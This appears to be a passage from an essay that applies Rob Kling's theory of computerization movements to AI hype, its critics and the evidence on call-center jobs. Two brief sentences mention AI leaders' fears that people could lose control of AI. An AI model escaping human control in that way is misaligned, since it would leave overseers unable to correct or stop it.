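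The typical text leaned moderately toward trust and was fairly one-sided, but the authors differed widely. The investor Marc Andreessen was at one extreme. At the other was a 2023 text on Anthropic's safety policy by the company's head, Dario Amodei, who also wrote one of the more optimistic essays. Trust generally increased after the launch of ChatGPT, and the camps moved further apart. The scores depend on Pérez-Urbina's judgment and weights, and only one of the 14 texts dates from 2025.

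The belief that computing is central to a reformed world fits this evidence best. In ten of the 14 texts, the author promised a much better or even utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable source of progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now", and suggested that the invention of computer chips capable of producing AI might be the most consequential fact in history so far. In her work on French enthusiasm for nuclear technology in the 1950s, the historian Gabrielle Hecht used the term "rupture talk" for such promises that a new technology will break humanity free of its past, according to a column in Communications of the ACM that also cites Kling.

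The belief that better technology will further reform society also fits. Andreessen wrote that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", including problems that technology created. More cautious authors most often responded to concerns about AI by acknowledging a risk, but Pérez-Urbina found that they often used the acknowledgment to introduce another technical solution.

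The belief that more computing is always better fits the AI case less well. Two of the executives whom Pérez-Urbina studied asked for restraints on AI. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wanted technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms "for maintaining societal control of AI", and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, argued in a 2020 piece that AI needs regulation. Someone who thought computing should have no limits would have little reason to ask for either.

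Such requests for regulation are still compatible with much of the belief Kling and Iacono described. That belief concerned how far computers should spread through social life, and rules on how companies build and use AI need not restrict that spread. An executive could accept strict regulation and still want AI in every school and office. Pichai's 2025 piece on an international AI summit had "a golden age of innovation" in its title.

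Some of AI's leaders accept that AI could leave people worse off. They warn that people might lose control of it, which would harm nearly everybody. Kling studied a different kind of loss, in which a clerk's job got worse while a manager's got better. A leader can warn about losing control of AI and still promise, as Altman did, prosperity that everyone will share.

There is least evidence for the belief that uncooperative people are the main barrier. Andreessen called the precautionary principle an enemy and claimed it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. Some of Pérez-Urbina's categories cover authors who attack critics or dismiss concerns as ignorance, but openly acknowledging concerns was more common than either.

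Hara and Rosenbaum were therefore right that utopianism is too narrow a description, though AI is a better example of this than spam. AI's promoters promise a far better world and warn of disaster, sometimes in the same essay. On a single scale from positive to negative, a text full of both hope and alarm would fall near the midpoint and look indifferent. Pérez-Urbina's two measures avoid this problem because such a text scores near zero on adherence but high on balance.

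### Opposition to data centers

AI also faces opposition from people outside the industry. Residents of many towns have objected to new data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. They usually complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

Davenport and Horton make a point that helps explain why the opposition takes this form. The Greek roots of "utopia" mean "no place", and they argue that a utopian technology exists in plans and speeches without being anywhere in particular. Data centers, however, are built in specific towns. People who have no opinion on whether AI will transform civilization may still object to a large building that uses their town's water, and they may judge the claim that nobody loses by whether their electricity bills go up.

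It is less clear whether this is a countermovement. Residents who fight a data center are resisting something the AI industry needs, but their complaints would apply equally to a chemical plant, and a person could oppose a data center and still use chatbots. A countermovement in Kling and Iacono's sense would need a shared objection to AI itself, or to the way companies are building it, and organizations that outlast a single local dispute. Town groups coordinating across states would be a sign of such a movement. The theory offers little more guidance here, and Davenport and Horton listed countermovements among the subjects that still needed research.

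### Whether the technology works

Evidence that AI has a movement behind it does not show whether AI works. In *Book Review*, which covers a large collection of studies in this tradition, Tonkin observes that a movement can exist whatever the real state of its technology. When Iacono and Kling wrote about the Internet, they asked how people came to believe that it would overcome distance and transform lives, and deliberately left open whether the belief was true.

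Researchers who share the theory can even disagree about which technologies succeeded. Hara and Rosenbaum counted the handheld digital organizer as a success because the Palm sold well after Apple's Newton had not. A chapter in the collection that Tonkin reviewed describes the same device as a failure that ended up in desk drawers. Both may be right, since the first judgment is based on sales and the second on use.

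The theory can explain why organizations buy a technology before they have evidence that it will help them. It doesn't show that AI must disappoint because its promoters sound like those of earlier waves. Movements promoted both the videophone of the 1960s, which failed, and e-mail, which succeeded. Evidence that a technology helps has to come from testing it and from finding out how people use it, as Kling did in Chattanooga.

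## Criticism of AI hype and forecasts of AI's effects

Most people read about a new computer technology before anyone has studied its effects, and Kling studied what they read as well as the technology itself. In *Reading "All About" Computerization*, Kling (1994) divided nonfiction about computers and society into five genres. Like romantic comedies or horror films, each genre has conventions that make it easy to follow but limit what an author can say.

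| Genre | What its authors do | Strength | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological utopianism | Present a technology as the key to a much better society | Gives people hope and a sense of direction | Exaggerates how easily society will change |
| Technological anti-utopianism | Present a technology as the key to a harsher society | Counters utopian optimism | Can encourage despair and inaction |
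| Social realism | Report in detail how people use computers in real settings | Concrete, and open to general readers | Seldom generalizes, and stays close to the present |
| Social theory | Develop explanations that apply across settings | Guides research in new situations | Abstract, and tends to play down facts that do not fit |
| Analytical reduction | Reduce a setting to a few concepts and examine how they are related, often with statistics | Systematic | Misses rare events and changes in people's understanding |

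Kling's Chattanooga study was social realism, and he classed the web model as social theory. One of his examples of analytical reduction was a survey by Starr Roxanne Hiltz of people who used four computer conferencing systems. For all four, improved productivity correlated most strongly with people's expectation that the system would improve it. Hiltz measured productivity by asking the users, so optimists may have given optimistic answers. People who expected more from a system may also have put more effort into it.

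### What utopian and anti-utopian writers leave out

Utopian authors, in Kling's sense, give a technology a key role in bringing about a good society. Predicting a pocket computer that understands speech, which would have amazed readers in 1994, did not by itself make an author utopian. The technology can change from one era to the next, as Kling (1990) noted in *Reading "all about" computerization*, an earlier version of the article, but utopian authors still assume that adopting it will make society harmonious and prosperous.

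One of Kling's examples was *Fifth Generation*, a book in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck promoted expert systems, AI programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment. They described how AI might help in medicine, libraries and the care of the elderly under ideal conditions, and ended with the hope of a "universal opulent society". Kling objected that they ignored the conditions under which people would probably use AI.

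Kling's most detailed example was a more modest one, software that schedules meetings by searching everyone's electronic calendar for a free hour. Frank Derfler, who reviewed such programs in 1989, saw that they are useless if people do not keep their calendars up to date. He proposed a technical remedy, a calendar that pops up while its owner is using another program. Kling thought this was sensible, but asked who would have to do the updating and who would make them do it. Jonathan Grudin, who studied such programs, found that they worked best for people with secretaries to maintain their calendars. These were often managers, who also called most of the meetings. Professionals without secretaries had to do extra work so that other people could schedule their time.

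Kling found four related faults in utopian writing. Its authors describe a world without serious conflict, in which people have whatever skills they need. When a technology causes problems, the authors expect more technology to solve them. They also present the changes they foresee as virtually certain. Kling called this certainty a "fatal flaw", because it makes one possible outcome look like the only likely one.

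Anti-utopian authors make the same mistake. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, warned in 1976 that databases of news would destroy history because people would come to accept as fact only what a database could hold. Abbe Mowshowitz predicted that office automation would subject clerks to factory discipline and gradually reduce the autonomy of many professionals. Kling objected that both wrote about the future with an authority they did not have. Mowshowitz had not considered that professionals might use their power to resist. Kling rewrote Weizenbaum's prediction as a conditional warning that a news database is dangerous to someone who uses no other source, but much less so to a historian who checks original documents.

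Kling preferred the three genres based on observation to romances and tragedies, which seldom show people negotiating their way through a difficult problem. A balance of hopeful and gloomy books would therefore not have satisfied him. He still thought romances and tragedies legitimate, because they explore the limits of what is possible.

Kling expected utopian writing to dominate popular and professional discussion in the 1990s. Press coverage of AI does not follow that pattern closely. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analyzed three leading American daily newspapers and found that their coverage was mostly cautious and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculation about the future. The tone was more positive when only a tool's developers or vendors discussed it. Three elite newspapers are a small part of what people read about AI, but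 this difference suggests that how utopian an article sounds depends a good deal on its sources.

### Recent critics of AI hype

In *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, Widder and Hicks (2024) place enthusiasm for AI in the history of technology. Promoters often present a new technology as inevitable, which encourages others to build around it. IBM, for example, had its customers' offices rearranged to suit its computers. Widder and Hicks argue that AI companies are doing much the same. AI is hard to remove once a business has built it into its routines, so even a poor product may become entrenched.

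They also argue that the harm from a bubble outlasts it. By 2024, plans to retire American coal plants had slowed by 40 percent, and politicians and lobbyists were citing the need to win an "AI war". Microsoft's emissions in 2023 were 30 percent higher than in 2020.

None of the 54 notes in Widder and Hicks's essay cites Kling, so its similarities to his work are parallels. Its account of how technologies become entrenched resembles social theory because it explains many cases by one mechanism. The rest of the essay is closer to anti-utopian writing because it mentions hardly any benefits of AI. Kling complained of the same imbalance in David Burnham's *The Rise of the Computer State*, which drew on dozens of interviews. Burnham criticized a government system for finding parents who avoided paying child support, and never suggested that it had any value.

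The forecast in their title was premature. Two years later, in *Prediction, hype, and fear*, Willcocks, Currie and colleagues (2026) still described heavy investment in AI, though they considered its effect on the demand side unproven.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack AI hype more broadly. They set out to expose false claims about AI, the damage it does to jobs, health, society and the environment, and who stands to gain. Their opening chapter, *An Introduction to AI Hype*, begins at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where the guests included a cofounder of Anthropic and OpenAI's head of preparedness. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), Bender and Hanna also argue that hype tends to recur as research continues. The paper itself argues that words such as "think" and "understand" lead people to overestimate AI.

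*The AI Con* emphasizes harm, as anti-utopian writing does. But anti-utopians such as Weizenbaum and Mowshowitz thought computers were powerful enough to remake society for the worse, while Bender and Hanna deny that AI can do much of what its sellers claim. In exposing those claims, they analyze how people talk about a technology, and Kling left that kind of work, including his own article, outside his five genres.

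*Can't stop the hype* (Kotliar, 2025) comes closest to what Kling wanted researchers to do. Kotliar asks what really happens in the "revolutions" that people attribute to AI, and what part hype plays in them. The article distinguishes five types of hype, gives six rules of thumb for identifying and exploring it, and calls for empirical research on both AI and its hype. In Kling's terms, this is a plan for social realism, with some social theory to organize the findings. The article's resemblance to Kling's work is not evidence that he influenced it, and the same is true of *The AI Con*.

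In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on exaggerated claims about a technology and helps to spread them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to software meant to recognize emotions. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. A law against that danger would not help a job applicant whom inaccurate software had misjudged. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act had a similar weakness, because they focused on mass emotional manipulation until campaigners drew attention to harms already happening.

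Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* extended Vinsel's point to predictions that AI will destroy humanity, and suggested that people make them when they have something to sell. That motive would not make a prediction false, and plenty of people who warn about AI do not sell AI products. Vinsel's argument resembles Kling's view that utopian and anti-utopian authors share their assumptions. But a warning about a system's power is criti-hype only if the system lacks that power, so anyone who calls a warning criti-hype needs evidence of what the system can do.

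### Doubts about capability and doubts about effects

A critic who calls AI "hype" may doubt that it will be able to do what its makers promise, or may accept that it will but doubt that this will produce the promised social effects. Liberal Currents' *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* raises a related objection to the word, arguing that it makes a dispute about AI sound as if the only issue were whether a tool works, when AI is also a series of political projects.

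Kling's argument mainly supports doubt about the predicted effects of AI, rather than about what it can do. He did not deny that a scheduling program could find a free hour in everyone's calendar. Ordinary phones are now pocket computers that understand speech, but this doesn't weaken his argument, because he never said such a device was impossible.

Willcocks and colleagues divide the subject further, into capability, adoption, value and consequence. For a chatbot that answers a bank's customers, capability is how well it can solve their problems, adoption is how far the bank uses it, value is what the bank gains after paying for the system and correcting its mistakes, and consequences include what happens to staff and customers. A capable chatbot may go unused, and a profitable one may leave customers worse off. Willcocks and colleagues also think researchers have neglected two dangers: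 criminals and other bad actors using AI on a large scale, and structural overdependence on imperfect AI, which occurs when adoption gets ahead of capability.

They are skeptical of the Gartner Hype Cycle, a consulting firm's well-known curve that shows expectations of a technology soaring, collapsing and partly recovering. Bareis (2026) notes in *Ask Me Anything* that other critics have called it a "folk theory" without any empirical basis. Expecting AI to disappoint because technologies always follow this curve is no better grounded than expecting it to succeed because progress is inevitable.

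Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, combines both doubts. Rehak rejects stories of AI as utopia or dystopia, much as Kling would have, but also describes language models as systems that statistically recombine existing texts. Rehak argues that they are built to imitate familiar forms of writing and that "nothing else is possible with this technology."

AI's achievements in 2026 refute that claim. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). In October, an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, found an algorithm that disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis,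 an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard for computers. It had no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). Claude could not have copied the answer from existing texts, because the question was open.

Calling AI empty hype is no longer reasonable. Widder and Hicks repeated a Goldman Sachs executive's opinion that AI was not designed to solve complex problems, and that part of their argument has turned out to be wrong. Their point about coal plants still stands, and it may become more serious if people use AI more as it improves. Rehak's view that companies and public agencies should be accountable for the systems they deploy doesn't depend on how well those systems reason.

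AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence about its effects elsewhere. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but no comparable check can confirm that a welfare agency has treated a family well. In Rehak's example of predictive policing, the software relied on the assumption that crime locations can be predicted somewhat like earthquakes. In some cases fewer than one prediction in a hundred was correct, and some systems disproportionately pointed to black neighborhoods. A more capable system trained on the same police records could repeat the bias.

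### Call centers and the evidence on jobs

Call centers are a useful test of forecasts about AI and employment because chatbots can plausibly answer callers' routine questions. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

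The Philippines, a major center of the industry, fared better. Its contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association's figure, reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026).

A context-dependent account can explain both results. Wages are higher in rich countries, so a company there saves more by replacing an agent with a chatbot. It may also send the calls its chatbot cannot handle to a country where agents cost less. Philippine firms could then gain work from technology that eliminates jobs elsewhere.

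However, the figures do not show whether this explanation is correct. Revelio's figure covers call centers, whereas the Philippine association counted a wider industry that also does other office work for foreign companies. Philippine call centers could have lost jobs while the rest of that industry grew. The figures also cover different periods, and a trade association has an interest in reporting growth. The global decline may have causes other than AI.

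Even with comparable figures, the contrast between countries might only reflect timing. If AI reduces call center employment everywhere but companies in rich countries adopt it first, employment in the Philippines would still look healthy for a few years. To test whether timing or local context explains the contrast, researchers could compare firms that handle similar calls and adopted similar software at about the same time. Kling's account would gain support if the change in employment at these firms depended on wages, contracts or who controlled the savings. If employment fell at much the same rate in all the firms, the differences between countries would probably be temporary.

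The evidence counts against the simplest forecasts. A fall of 5.3 percent in almost three years is far from the end of an industry, and some workers had to accept lower pay, which contradicts the utopian belief that nobody loses from computerization.

### Whether very capable AI would override local differences

Kling's evidence came from software that needed a lot of human help. Audiola's inventory program depended on staff who understood it, and Lotus Notes depended on consultants having time to learn it. A very capable AI system might not need such help, because it could learn a firm's procedures from its files, enter its own data and repair its own programs. If it also did the consultants' work, the rules for promoting consultants would no longer affect the result. Competition could then remove much of the remaining variation between firms, as those that kept their old arrangements lost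 customers to firms that changed them.

The work of Kling and his colleagues partly supports this objection. Electronic mail, for example, spread under the same rules that held back Notes. Kling also admitted that social realists had no systematic way to analyze powerful technologies that were not yet in use. He thought the present might be a poor guide to the future if technologies or social arrangements changed substantially. He was tempted to explore new genres that would combine the detail of social realism with the utopians' interest in the future, but he did not develop one in the article.

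From Kling's standpoint, one can reply that many of the differences he studied did not come from technical limitations. The agencies in Chattanooga avoided a working system to protect their independence. Better software would not have changed that motive, and might have strengthened it by making the system more threatening. However capable AI becomes, people will disagree about who may use it, who keeps the savings and who pays for its errors. Two countries could automate their call centers with identical software and to the same extent, but the consequences would be very different if one taxed the profits to support former agents and the other did nothing.

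This reply concedes that forecasts based on training time, staffing or data entry will lose their force as AI takes over those tasks. It also assumes that people will keep control of AI, which some of the industry's leaders are not sure of. And people will disagree about any technology, so an analyst still has to name the particular conflict and predict its result.

If the objection is right, firms and countries with different rules should get increasingly similar results from AI as it becomes more capable. Researchers can check this, but the call center figures are too rough to show whether it is happening.
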